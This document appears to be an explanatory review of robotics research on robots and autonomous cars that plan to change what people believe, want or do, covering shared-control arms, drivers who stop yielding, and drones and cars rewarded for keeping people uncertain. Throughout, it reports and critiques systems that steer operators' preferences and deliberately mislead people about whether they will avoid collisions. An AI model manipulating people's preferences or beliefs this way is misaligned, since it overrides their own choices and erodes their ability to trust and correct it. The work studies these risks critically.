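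## Steering an operator towards another goal or preference

The teaching robot earned reward for correcting what operators believed about the arm. In a second set of simulations, Tian and colleagues rewarded the robot only for helping with a task. It still changed what operators wanted, because the task went better when it did.

The simulated operators understood the arm, which no longer lagged. In one task, the operator wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot's sensors have detected this. In the other task, the operator wants to move the gripper in a straight line to a cup. The robot has information that this approach often ends in a failed grasp and that it is safer to go above the cup and come straight down.

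The operator's internal model is therefore a goal in the tray task and their preferences, the weights Q and R, in the cup task.

### How the simulated operators change their minds

Some of the operators were gradient learners like those in the earlier simulations, except that the executed command changed their goal or preferences and not their beliefs about the arm. The others were Bayesian learners, who hold a probability for each possibility and update it by

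new probability ∝ P(executed command | goal) × old probability

where P comes from the action model. Suppose an operator gives the tray with room a probability of 10% and a full tray 90%. The arm then makes a move that is four times as likely from someone heading for the tray with room. The operator's probability for that tray rises to 31%, and two more such moves raise it to 64% and then 88%.

The robot supplies half of the executed command, so it can produce this evidence itself. The simulated operators treat its push as information about where the object should go, and they come to prefer the tray that has room, though they never learn that the others are full.

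### A reward with no term for persuasion

In the tray task, the robot's reward for each step is

r = −(x − θ*)ᵀQ(x − θ*) − uᵀRu − ‖u − u_H‖²

where x is the position of the arm, θ* is now the tray with room, and u and u_H are again the executed command and the operator's. The robot loses reward for being far from that tray, for using effort and for overriding the operator. In the cup task, it uses the weights for the safer approach.

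The operator's goal, θ_H, doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects the operator's commands. As long as the operator wants a full tray, the robot has to either let the arm go the wrong way or take a penalty for overriding the commands. Once the robot changes the operator's mind, it no longer has to do either. The robot plans with the learning rule, using the same method as the teaching robot, so it can take this benefit into account.

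A small example shows the effect on how much the robot corrects the operator. Let g be the difference between the operator's command and the command that would suit the task, and let the robot cancel an amount p of it. Each step adds a penalty of (g − p)² for the remaining error and p² for overriding the operator. If the operator closes 20% of the gap between their own command and the executed one, the next step starts with a difference of g − 0.2p. A robot that assumes the operator's preferences are fixed chooses p = 0.5g, which is best for the current step alone, while a robot that plans for the operator's adaptation chooses p = 0.69g.

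| Step | Difference, fixed preferences assumed | Push | Difference, learning planned for | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The planning robot pushes harder than the other robot for the first eight steps and more gently from the ninth. Over a long interaction, both robots push by the same total amount. The planning robot's penalty for overriding the operator is 41% higher, but its penalty for task errors is 72% lower, which reduces its total penalty by 15%.

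Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in both tasks. The robot that planned with the fitted learning rule pushed hard at first, which changed operators' minds sooner. It then needed to help less and had a lower task cost. The robot that assumed fixed preferences pushed too little to change the operator's mind. After repeatedly incurring a penalty for the disagreement, it stopped pushing and just executed the operator's commands. The fixed-preference robot in the table does better because even its gentle pushes eventually change the operator's mind.

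### Whether real people would go along

Tian and colleagues' user study covered only the arm's bias, so they tested none of this on real people. Sagheb and colleagues point out that a robot can influence someone only if the robot's performance depends on what the person does and the person is willing to change in response. The simulated operators always changed in response because their learning rules made them do so.

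Evidence from real people is mixed. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), 99 people chose between three bins of unfamiliar sweets, which they could keep. Before they chose, a robot arm moved towards the bin that their eye movements suggested they liked most, towards the one they seemed to like least, or stayed still. When the arm moved towards the predicted favourite, 42% chose it, compared with 33% when the arm stayed still. With 33 people in each group, this difference wasn't significant, and neither was the effect of moving towards the bin they seemed to like least.

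The predictions were also poor, at 44% correct in an earlier round where guessing would have given 33%, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Some participants did reconsider, including one who felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin and so switched to a different one. Newman and colleagues also cite a 15-person experiment in which moving robots changed the intentions of about two-thirds of participants, though the effect weakened as people became familiar with the robots.

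People may also dislike the hard early pushes that the planner favours. In a 12-person study in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), eight people ranked one of the assistance methods last, and users complained that it often resisted their inputs. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. A fully autonomous robot took less effort to use, but by the end they were on average more satisfied when they controlled the robot themselves. The planner's reward includes a penalty for overriding the operator, but the designer sets its size, and nobody asked the operators how much they minded being overridden.

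### Which preferences should count

Tian and colleagues assume that the robot "knows best", but their planner would work just as well with a θ* that was wrong or that served someone else. The assumption seems harmless when the question is which tray has room, though a robot whose sensors mistook a full tray for an empty one would steer the operator to it just as effectively. Any robot whose reward depends on what a person does has some incentive to change what the person wants, if it can.

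Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general formulation of this problem. A Dynamic Reward MDP consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of physical states, A the set of actions and Θ the set of mental states the person could be in. The transition function T gives the probability of the next physical and mental state together. Each mental state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another.

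Tian and colleagues also include the person's mental state in the planning problem, but this doesn't determine which reward function to use to evaluate outcomes. They always use θ*. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward and point out that choosing one is a value judgement.

Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at 100. Over ten steps, the totals depend on whose ratings the system uses:

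| Ratings used | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob's at each moment | 800 | 100 |
| Bob's final ones | 1,000 | 100 |

Leaving Bob alone scores best only under the original ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks comes closest to using the ratings at each moment, while the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles using the final ratings.

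Serving a person's original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one even if he began to change his mind. Serving a fixed preference can also drive someone away from it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

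Another of their hypothetical cases, closer to robotics, is a cooking game in which a player enjoys a job more each time they do it. Each soup takes three onion deliveries but only one plate delivery. A player who starts out liking only plate delivery would put 87.5% of the weight on onions after three onion deliveries. A robot that maximizes the player's enjoyment at each moment therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives in and carries onions.

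Planning over a shorter period prevents some of this. When each moment is scored by Bob's ratings at that moment, converting him earns 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps it earns 100, compared with 30. But other kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Misleading headlines get a click at once, while the damage to a reader's trust counts only in a longer plan.

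Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows only plans that every reachable version of the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. Bob's original self objects to any plan that shows him conspiracy theories, so the system can only leave him alone. Designers must either let the system help only when no version of the person would object, which may hardly ever happen, or decide for themselves which influence is acceptable.

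They can't make that decision from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge a woman named Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired and approves of them once she has energy. The formal problem has the same structure and numbers as Bob's, yet many people would find the nudges acceptable.

### When only a subgoal moves

In a footnote, Tian and colleagues reply to this kind of worry by suggesting that the operator's reward could be seen as fixed, with only their subgoals changing. Someone who wants to put an object where it fits has the same aim before and after switching trays, and would approve of the switch at both times. ParetoUD would allow a robot to help with the switch.

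This reply works if the operator cares about the tray only as a means and the robot is right about which one has room. It fails if the operator chose a particular tray because they keep their medicine there. A good test is whether the operator would switch after being told that the other trays were full. The simulated operators never learned that fact, so we can't tell from the simulations whether the robot is correcting a mistake or overriding a wish. A robot that tilted its camera to show the operator the full trays would give them the actual reason to switch and leave the decision to them.

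Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief about the world generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants. But they warn that designers who separate the two still need to use judgement. If a robot's score depends on what the person believes, the robot may be able to raise its score by deceiving them. One remedy is to judge outcomes by what the person would think of them with correct beliefs, though the designer then has to decide which beliefs are correct.

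According to Tian and colleagues, a robot also often won't fully represent the difference between means and ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm a small confusion between the two can do. In its example, an agent can reach a very rewarding state only rarely, and only by passing through an unpleasant one. If the agent's learned reward gives the unpleasant state even a twentieth of the rewarding state's value, the agent may stay there forever, which is the worst possible result for the person.

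Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this confusion, because people choose things partly for what those things will lead to. They prove severe harm only in the small example, though they expect similar problems elsewhere. In the tray task, a robot that mistook the operator's usual tray for an end in itself would have no reason to suggest another when that tray filled up.

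### Limits on changing people

Later work has looked for rules about which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences depends on the reason for the change. A later choice may deserve more weight if it reflects a better-formed view, but there is still no good method for finding out how different people come to change their preferences.

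In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider ParetoUD too conservative because it would often recommend doing nothing. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and propose letting a system improve people's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. Their model has separate variables for beliefs and preferences, and divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. The choice of a tray would usually be a practical goal, which people often revise while keeping the aim behind it.

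One proposed limit covers conflict between these layers:

Σ γᵗ·D(t) ≤ ε

Here D(t) measures how strongly the layers disagree about what to do at time t, γ sets how much weight later conflict gets, and ε is the total conflict allowed. A robot that talked someone into working longer hours, at the expense of the family they were working to support, would use up this allowance. Another limit requires that people approve in hindsight of what happened. By itself, this would permit Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob approves, so preventing it depends largely on the further limits that Kanwal and Tran want on manipulation and distorted beliefs. They present their equations as a starting point, and someone would still have to choose ε.

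*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one person to populations. It warns that systems which hold people closely to their past preferences will suit those people less and less as their surroundings change.

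## Drivers who stop yielding to an autonomous car

Tian and colleagues' simulated operators kept the same learning rule throughout, but real people can stop responding as they used to. The clearest evidence comes from driving. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a car that gets drivers to slow down by merging in front of them. It planned around how drivers would respond to it, whereas earlier autonomous cars had mostly predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. The planner produced the merge without anyone programming it.

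In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues tested whether such a car still influences people who meet it repeatedly. Its influence faded within a dozen encounters on each road. In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues reported the study again, along with a model in which a driver's way of responding can change.

### Twelve encounters on each road

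The car in the study played the leader in a Stackelberg game. It chose the actions that would earn it the most reward if the driver gave the best reply:

a_R* = argmax R_R(a_R, a_H*(a_R)), where a_H*(a_R) = argmax R_H(a_R, a_H)

Here a_R and a_H are the actions of the robot and the human over a whole encounter, and R_R and R_H are their total rewards. The car gained reward by slowing the driver down and lost 10 for a collision. It assumed that the driver wanted to go fast and would lose 100 for a collision. Such a driver should brake when a car cuts in. The car also treated each encounter as a new game, so it kept using the same tactics.

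Participants met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

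The table compares the first encounter with the last. Negative values mean that people passed more often, or drove further, at the end.

| Road | Online, choice to pass | In person, distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Z = −5.80, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.95, p < 0.001 |
| Highway | Z = −4.58, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.84, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
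| Roundabout | Z = −1.16, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |

The roundabout is an exception for the online participants but not for the people who drove in person. The online participants rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so they could hardly yield less often.

The study had no comparison group that met a different kind of car 12 times, so some of the change may reflect practice at getting past cars in general, since people had practised only on empty roads. People lost only points if they crashed, which may have made them bolder than they would be in real traffic.

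Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had already found that people learn to exploit a more timid car. Their online participants crossed a one-lane bridge 20 times and earned more money the sooner they got across. The autonomous car backed off whenever someone drove onto the bridge, even when the car had the right of way. Of the 18 people who met this car, 16 pushed in at least once, and all 16 did it again.

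Another 37 people met a car that retaliated. It honked at a driver who pushed in, then blocked the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round. In the simplified game the researchers used for planning, pushing in gained a driver about 2 cents but cost at least 8 cents in the next round. Of the 31 people who pushed in at least once, 14 never did it again, which differed significantly from the first group (p = 0.0016).

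So drivers' behaviour depends on how the car has treated them before, and a car can use this to discourage as well as encourage them. But the researchers wrote the rule for retaliation by hand. They also report that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did.

### A strategy and a rule for changing it

In Sagheb and colleagues' model, the driver's current strategy (z) and the response rule that changes it (φ) are both hidden variables. A driver might start with the rule "slow down if the car merges" and, after enough merges, switch to "speed up if the car merges".

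The same description applies to the operator with the lagging arm, where z would be the operator's estimate of the lag and φ would include the learning rate. That rate was fixed at 0.2 in the earlier example, but here it could rise or fall with experience. In Tian and colleagues' fitted model, φ would be the neural network's weights, which stayed fixed after training.

The person's action depends on the physical situation s and the current strategy:

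a_H(t) = π_H(s(t), z(t))

Three functions then give the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t))

z(t+1) = g_s(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), z(t), φ(t))

φ(t+1) = g_l(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), φ(t))

The function f is the physics, g_s describes short-term changes in strategy and g_l describes long-term changes in the response rule. Replacing a_H with π_H(s, z) leaves the robot's action as the only outside input. If x stands for the combined state (s, z, φ), the joint dynamics are

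x(t+1) = [F(x(t), a_R(t)), G_S(x(t), a_R(t)), G_L(x(t), a_R(t))]

The planning problem is then a MOMDP, which Sagheb and colleagues write as

⟨X, A_R, (F, G_S, G_L), O, r_R, H⟩

where X is the set of combined states, A_R the robot's possible actions, O its possible observations, r_R its reward and H the number of time steps. At each step, the robot observes the physical situation and the person's previous action. It has to infer z and φ.

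If there are N encounters of T steps each, H is N × T. The planner therefore accounts for how a merge now may affect the driver's behaviour many encounters later, whereas the Stackelberg car plans only to the end of the current encounter.

The response rule φ affects the person's driving only through their strategy z, so the robot can learn φ only from how z changes after the robot merges or holds back. This usually takes several encounters.

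### Leaving out the change in the rule

The two families of earlier methods that Sagheb and colleagues derive from this MOMDP both leave out the change in φ.

To get the game-theoretic methods, suppose that the driver can see everything the robot is about to do. Then z can stand for the robot's whole plan,

z(t+1) = a_R

and φ is empty. The robot knows its own plan, so no part of the state is hidden, and the MOMDP becomes an ordinary MDP. If the driver gives the best reply to the plan, this is the Stackelberg game described above. The derivation takes more than dropping φ, however, because the general model lets people see only what the robot has already done.

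Latent-strategy methods keep z as a hidden variable that the robot has to infer, but the response rule stays constant:

φ(t+1) = φ(t)

The robot plans using its best guesses for z and φ and assumes it will know both at the next step. This shortcut from the first section, known as QMDP, gives a robot no reason to gather information.

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) used a method of this kind to teach a robot arm to play air hockey. Its opponent, another robot, aimed away from wherever the arm had last blocked. The arm learned from its own movements and rewards to represent the opponent's strategy and predict how its blocks would change that strategy. It could then lead the opponent to aim where the arm blocked best.

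Xie and colleagues begin their paper with a driver who slows down behind an autonomous car at the first encounter. The car then brakes for no apparent reason, and the driver goes around it next time. A fixed response rule can describe this driver, because it can base the driver's next strategy on what the car did last time. But their network predicts the next strategy from the latest encounter alone, so it would have more difficulty with someone who loses patience gradually over ten encounters.

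Sagheb and colleagues also put the method from Parekh and Losey's *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) in this family, which isn't quite accurate. The robot using that method infers a person's current response rule from their last few strategies, so it can detect when the rule changes. *RILI* (2022), an earlier paper on the same method, notes that real users' rules can change constantly. But the robot treats these changes as random and doesn't model how its own actions cause them, so it can't plan to prevent or encourage them.

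A small example with invented numbers shows how much worse the car does under each simplification. A driver follows one of two rules when the car merges, either yielding to it or passing it. The car gains 2 points if it merges and the driver yields, loses 2 if it merges and the driver passes, and gets 0 if it holds back. Each merge has a 20% chance of switching a driver from yielding to passing, and each time the car holds back, a driver who passes has a 20% chance of going back to yielding.

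| What the car assumes | What it ends up doing | Average reward per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| The driver always yields | Merges every time | −2 |
| The driver's latest response shows a permanent rule | Stops merging after the driver first passes | 0 |
| The rule changes, and the car will know it at the next encounter | Holds back seven times after the driver passes, then tries again | 0.49 |
| The rule changes, and the car learns it only by merging | Holds back five times, then tries again | 0.50 |

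These are long-run averages. A car that merges every time does well at first if the driver begins by yielding, but its expected reward is negative from the fifth encounter on. Allowing for changes in the rule makes the largest difference here. Planning to gather information adds little, though it would matter more if the car had other ways to test the driver.

### Simulated drivers

Sagheb and colleagues first compared the full model with the Stackelberg car on simulated highway drivers over 100 encounters. Each driver began as a follower who responded to the car. If the car merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver became a leader and expected the car to respond. After a crash, the driver became a follower again. With the full model, drivers made less progress, there were fewer collisions and the car earned more reward (p < 0.001 for each).

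They then compared the full model with Parekh and Losey's method in three tasks, using 50 simulated people per task and 100 encounters each. In one task, the robot chased someone around a circle. In another, it tried to overtake a driver who changed lanes. In the third, it reached for an object on a table to get the person to choose the same one. The robot influenced the simulated people more often with the full model in all three tasks (p < 0.001).

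The highway simulation considerably favored the full model, because φ represented whether the driver was playing as leader or follower, and the simulated driver switched between exactly those roles. A real driver's response rule may not match any of the model's options.

### Twenty drivers and three cars

For the study with people, Sagheb and colleagues recruited 20 college-age drivers. After about five minutes of practice on each road, each person had 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection with each of three cars, 180 encounters in all. The order varied between participants. The cars all had the same reward as in the earlier study but chose their actions differently:

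- The Stackelberg car planned each encounter as a separate game.
- The noisy car made the same plan and then added a random amount, zero on average, to its action at every time step.
- The full-model car planned with the MOMDP. It used POMCPOW, an algorithm that finds approximate solutions by simulating possible futures from many guesses about the hidden state.

In the example runs the researchers plot, all three cars got drivers to slow down or yield at first. After 30 encounters, drivers had found ways to avoid slowing down or yielding for the Stackelberg and noisy cars, but the full-model car still slowed them on the highway and crossed in front of them at the intersection.

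| Measure | Effect of car type, highway | Effect of car type, intersection | Result for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's progress | F = 97.7, p < 0.001 | F = 25.9, p < 0.001 | Less than with either other car |
| Car's reward | F = 21.0, p < 0.001 | F = 19.8, p < 0.001 | More than either other car |
| Collisions | F = 8.6, p = 0.003 | F = 75.2, p < 0.001 | Similar to the noisy car on the highway (p = 0.87), fewer than both at the intersection |

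For the comparison of rewards, the paper names the full model twice where it evidently means the noisy car the second time.

These p-values are probably too small. The analysis has 599 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it treated 600 encounters (20 people × 30) as independent, although encounters with the same driver are likely to be similar. If the difference between two cars had a correlation of 0.2 across a driver's encounters, the F values would shrink by a factor of about seven. The results for progress on the highway and collisions at the intersection would still be clearly significant, but progress at the intersection would be borderline and the differences in reward would no longer be significant. The actual correlation could be higher or lower.

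The reported tests also compare averages over all 30 encounters. The full-model car had more influence overall, but the tests don't check whether its influence faded more slowly, which was the main point of the new model. The evidence for slower fading is the pattern in the plotted runs.

More influence hurt the drivers' scores, since they earned points for making progress and the car earned reward for slowing them down. Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in the person's behaviour that raises the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. On a real road, slowing a speeding driver might benefit everyone, but the planner would be just as likely to slow a careful one.

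### What the noisy car rules out

The Stackelberg car may have lost its influence simply because it was easy to anticipate. If so, any randomness might help, even without a model of how drivers change. The noisy car tested this, but its random movements didn't keep people yielding as well as the full model did.

This makes sense because small random movements don't change the car's plan. A driver who has learned that the car will merge can pass it without knowing exactly how it will steer. In the 2022 version of the noisy controller, the designers also limited the noise so that it was unlikely to cause a collision, which kept the car close to its original plan.

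In a survey taken after driving with each car, participants rated the full-model car as harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < 0.05) or the noisy one (p < 0.001). They also felt they had to change their own driving more with it than with either of the others (p < 0.05). The car was hard to predict because its planner varied its actions based on what it inferred about the driver, not because its reward included anything for being unpredictable.

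The study therefore does not show whether the car kept its influence by modelling people or by being unpredictable in ways that mattered to them. A useful control would have been a car that merged as often as the full-model car but at random times. If drivers had yielded to it just as often, the model of φ would have added little. There is some reason to suspect this, because in the researchers' drone study, a drone that switched at random between crossing boldly and cautiously also kept its right of way.

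### How general the model is

Sagheb and colleagues call their framework unified and say that it doesn't tie the robot to any particular model of the person. The equations are very general, but they can't be used to predict anything until someone decides what z and φ stand for and how each can change. The team made different choices for different tasks, and other researchers have made others.

| Task | z | φ |
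|---|---|---|
| Chase around a circle | Where the person hides | How the person picks the next hiding place |
| Overtaking | The lane the driver moves into | How the driver picks a lane |
| Reaching for objects | The person's target | How the person picks the next target |
| Crossing paths with a drone | The person's reward function | What the person thinks the drone's reward is |
| Lane merging, in Mun and colleagues | The driver's weights on progress and safety | How far the driver expects the car to give way |

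In the last two rows, φ is the person's internal model of the robot. In the first three, it is closer to a habit, and the person need not believe anything about the robot. The same equations cover both, but the designer has to know which one φ represents, because a robot that can change someone's belief by acting differently may not be able to change a habit that way. Sagheb and colleagues don't state which meanings they gave z and φ in the study with 20 drivers, so it is hard to tell what assumptions about the drivers were built into the car.

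The two levels are also closer to earlier models than they seem. One can combine z and φ into a single hidden variable that changes by a fixed rule, (G_S, G_L). By Sagheb and colleagues' own strict definition, their model is static one level up, because the way people change their response rules never changes. A driver who lost patience faster with each new car might need a third level. In practice, having two levels helps by separating what can change during an encounter from what changes over many, and by requiring designers to specify the slower process that earlier methods tended to omit.

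Solving the problem also takes a lot of computation. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes intractable as the states and actions gain dimensions, and their experiments involved only one person at a time. If z and φ could each take ten values, the robot would have to track probabilities over 100 combinations for one driver, 10,000 for two and a million for three. Their simulated cars moved as points, which made the physics much simpler than a real car's.

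Mun and colleagues kept the two-level equations for their lane-merging car but replaced the solver, which they considered too slow. Their planner tracks 20 guesses about φ, each with 50 guesses about z, but looks ahead using only the averages. Like QMDP, it therefore assigns no value to testing the driver. It compares 100 possible action sequences and takes about 0.11 seconds per step, fast enough to run on a real vehicle.

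## Robots that stay hard to predict

Drivers got past the Stackelberg car once they had learned what it would do, so one remedy is to make a robot harder to learn about. Two controllers do this by rewarding the robot for keeping people unsure about it, which slows their learning. One is for a drone that crosses people's paths, and the other is for a car that merges into their lane.

### A reward for the person's uncertainty

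In the drone's version of the two-level model, φ represents the person's internal model of the drone as probabilities over its possible goals. The most important of these goals is avoiding collisions. Someone who is sure the drone has this goal can keep walking and let it back off.

An exact planner would have to consider every way the interaction could develop over many crossings. QMDP avoids this by assuming that the robot will know everything about the person at the next step. Sagheb and colleagues postpone that moment by one step, so the drone has to plan for the change in belief that its next action causes but can ignore all later ones. They call this the one-step approximation. A planner of this kind maximizes

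reward now + value of the situation after one update

The researchers replace the second part with the person's uncertainty, which gives

R = Σ r(s) + λ·H(φ(t+1))

The sum is the drone's ordinary reward, H is the entropy of the person's internal model after the next update, and λ sets how much that entropy is worth. To predict the update, the drone uses the rule

new belief ∝ old belief × exp(R)

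where R is the total reward that the drone's behaviour would earn under each aim the person considers. Behaviour that would suit an aim well makes that aim more believable.

This isn't a strict derivation. Looking one step ahead explains why the next change in belief matters, but not why uncertainty is valuable. Sagheb and colleagues had added the same reward to the Stackelberg game in 2022, before they had the MOMDP. By choosing a positive λ, the designer assumes that an uncertain person will yield, since the formula doesn't calculate whether they will.

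Suppose a person thinks the drone is equally likely to be careful or bold, which is 1 bit of entropy. The drone then crosses in a way that is four times as likely for a bold drone as for a careful one. The probability that it is careful falls to 20%, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits. A second bold crossing would reduce the probability to 6% and the entropy to 0.32 bits, while a cautious one would restore them to 50% and 1 bit. The cautious crossing would leave 0.68 bits more entropy, so the drone will choose it if 0.68λ is worth more than the time it loses.

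With a large enough λ, this drone alternates between bold and cautious crossings. A person who noticed the pattern could predict every crossing, though the model would still represent that person as highly uncertain. The real drone switched at random, which avoids the problem. A person who expected it to be bold about half the time would understand its behaviour well but still couldn't predict its next crossing.

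### Eleven people and a drone

In the user study, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower. Each time someone set off, a drone flew across their path. The Stackelberg drone always backed off when the person came within a fixed radius. The one-step drone used a smaller radius on some crossings and a larger one on others. Each person made 25 crossings with each drone, and the researchers measured how long the drone spent in reverse.

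The Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time backing up (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). The degrees of freedom don't match the design, since 11 people with 25 pairs of crossings each would give 274, and the test treats crossings by the same person as independent. Despite both problems, the difference is large enough to remain significant at the 5% level. If every crossing by the same person had come out the same, leaving only 11 independent comparisons, t would still be about 2.4 to 2.6.

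There is less evidence that the one-step drone was better at keeping its influence over time. The Stackelberg drone reversed more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant (t(10) = −1.45). The reported p of 0.09 seems to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18. The one-step drone may simply have had more influence from the start.

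The measure also depends partly on the radius. A drone that backs off only when someone is very close may spend less time in reverse even if people walk as before. Crossings with a larger radius would have the opposite effect, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

The study had no control in which the drone chose its radius by coin toss, which would have shown whether the entropy calculation adds anything. In 2022, the researchers compared the entropy reward with random noise, but only on simulated drivers. The entropy reward slowed all five types of driver more than noise did. Two of the five were trained to copy the actions of real drivers, from either their first four or their last four encounters with the Stackelberg car. These imitations presumably had no internal model of the car for the entropy reward to keep uncertain, so something else about how the entropy-rewarded car drove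 must have slowed them.

Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may mislead people to keep its influence. Their drone misleads people about whether it will avoid a collision, which is probably what people nearby most need to know. They demonstrated the drone before the study so that people would feel comfortable near it, but they report no ratings of comfort or trust from the study.

### A slow belief and a fast strategy

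In July 2026, Mun and colleagues published BAIT, a controller meant to keep this kind of influence while losing less trust. The car starts ahead of a driver in the next lane and tries to merge in front. The driver can yield or speed up and block the merge.

The driver's belief φ ranges from 0 (the car won't give way) to 1 (the car will give way). The driver's strategy z is the weight they put on making progress and on staying safe. In the model, a driver who expects the car to give way puts more weight on progress and is more likely to block the car.

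The car tracks both with a particle filter, a method that keeps a set of guesses and gives more weight to those that explain the observations better. This filter has two layers, with a separate set of guesses about the strategy under each guess about the belief. At each step it does the following:

- It moves the guesses. Each belief drifts slightly, with a 2% chance of being replaced by a random value, and each strategy moves halfway towards the one that the model associates with its belief, plus some noise.
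- It reweights the strategies by how probable they make the driver's last five actions, with older actions counting less.
- It reweights the beliefs by how well their strategies explain those actions, and by how the car itself has just behaved.

When too few guesses carry most of the weight, the filter replaces the unlikely ones.

The filter uses the autonomous car's own behaviour as evidence of what the driver expects, because the driver can see it. If the car cuts in closely, the filter treats this as a sign that the driver now expects it to insist. Its estimate of the driver's expectations can therefore change even if the driver does nothing different. At each step, the filter scores the gap and closing speed and keeps a moving average of the scores, with a learning rate of 0.25. It uses this evidence only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the autonomous car is ahead.

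The slow belief changes only a little more slowly than the fast strategy. An old belief loses half its influence on the moving average in about 2.4 updates, while a strategy moves halfway to its target in one. Each simulator step lasts one second, so after ten seconds of updates, less than 6% of the earlier average remains. A driver's opinion of a car they have met 19 times presumably lasts longer.

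### Costs for influence and trust

The car chooses its actions using model predictive path integral control. It generates possible sequences of controls for the next five seconds and, for each, predicts the driver's actions, the movement of both cars and the changes in belief and strategy. It then averages the sequences, giving the most weight to those that score best. Five seconds is too short to include the next merge, so the car again uses entropy as a proxy for the benefits of influence later on.

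The cost of a predicted belief is

β·C_infl + (1 − β)·C_trust

where β is 1 for pure influence and 0 for pure trust. The two parts are

C_infl = 0.8·(1 − H)² + 0.2·φ²

C_trust = 0.9·H² + 0.1·(1 − φ)²

Here H is the entropy of φ when φ is read as the probability that the car will yield. These formulas give the following costs:

| Driver's belief that the car will yield | Influence cost | Trust cost |
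|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver thinks the car has about a one-in-three chance of yielding. The trust cost is lowest when the driver is sure that the car will yield, but it is nearly as low when the driver is sure that it won't, because the formula mostly equates trust with certainty.

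A separate constraint covers collisions and failed merges. If a sequence's average task cost plus one standard deviation exceeds 2.5, the planner adds a penalty of a billion, which effectively excludes the sequence no matter how uncertain it would keep people. But the constraint relies on the model's predictions of the driver, so it can't rule out a crash with a driver who behaves unexpectedly.

BAIT has three versions. The trust version keeps β at 0, the influence version keeps it at 1, and the switching version chooses between these settings before each merge. It uses the influence setting if fewer than 60% of its last five merges succeeded or if its estimate of φ is above 0.7, and the trust setting otherwise. The switching version therefore gives way predictably until the driver seems to count on it.

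### Thirty drivers

Mun and colleagues tested the three versions on 30 people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person had 20 merges with each version, in an order that varied between people, and rated each version from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

| Version | Trust | Comfort | Feeling tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 | 5 |
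| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People trusted the switching version more than the influence version (p = 0.0128), but its median trust rating of 3 was below the middle of the scale. It also left them as tense as the influence version did. The trust version was significantly better than both others on comfort and tension (p < 0.005 for each comparison). People also found it easier to anticipate than the switching version (medians of 6 and 4, p = 0.003).

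Drivers yielded more to the switching version than to the trust version, measured by how far they got along the road (p < 0.01). With the trust version, they got further as the merges went on. The switching and influence versions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.811), which Mun and colleagues describe as equivalent efficacy. There is no sign that switching made the car much less influential, although a high p-value doesn't show that the two versions were equally effective.

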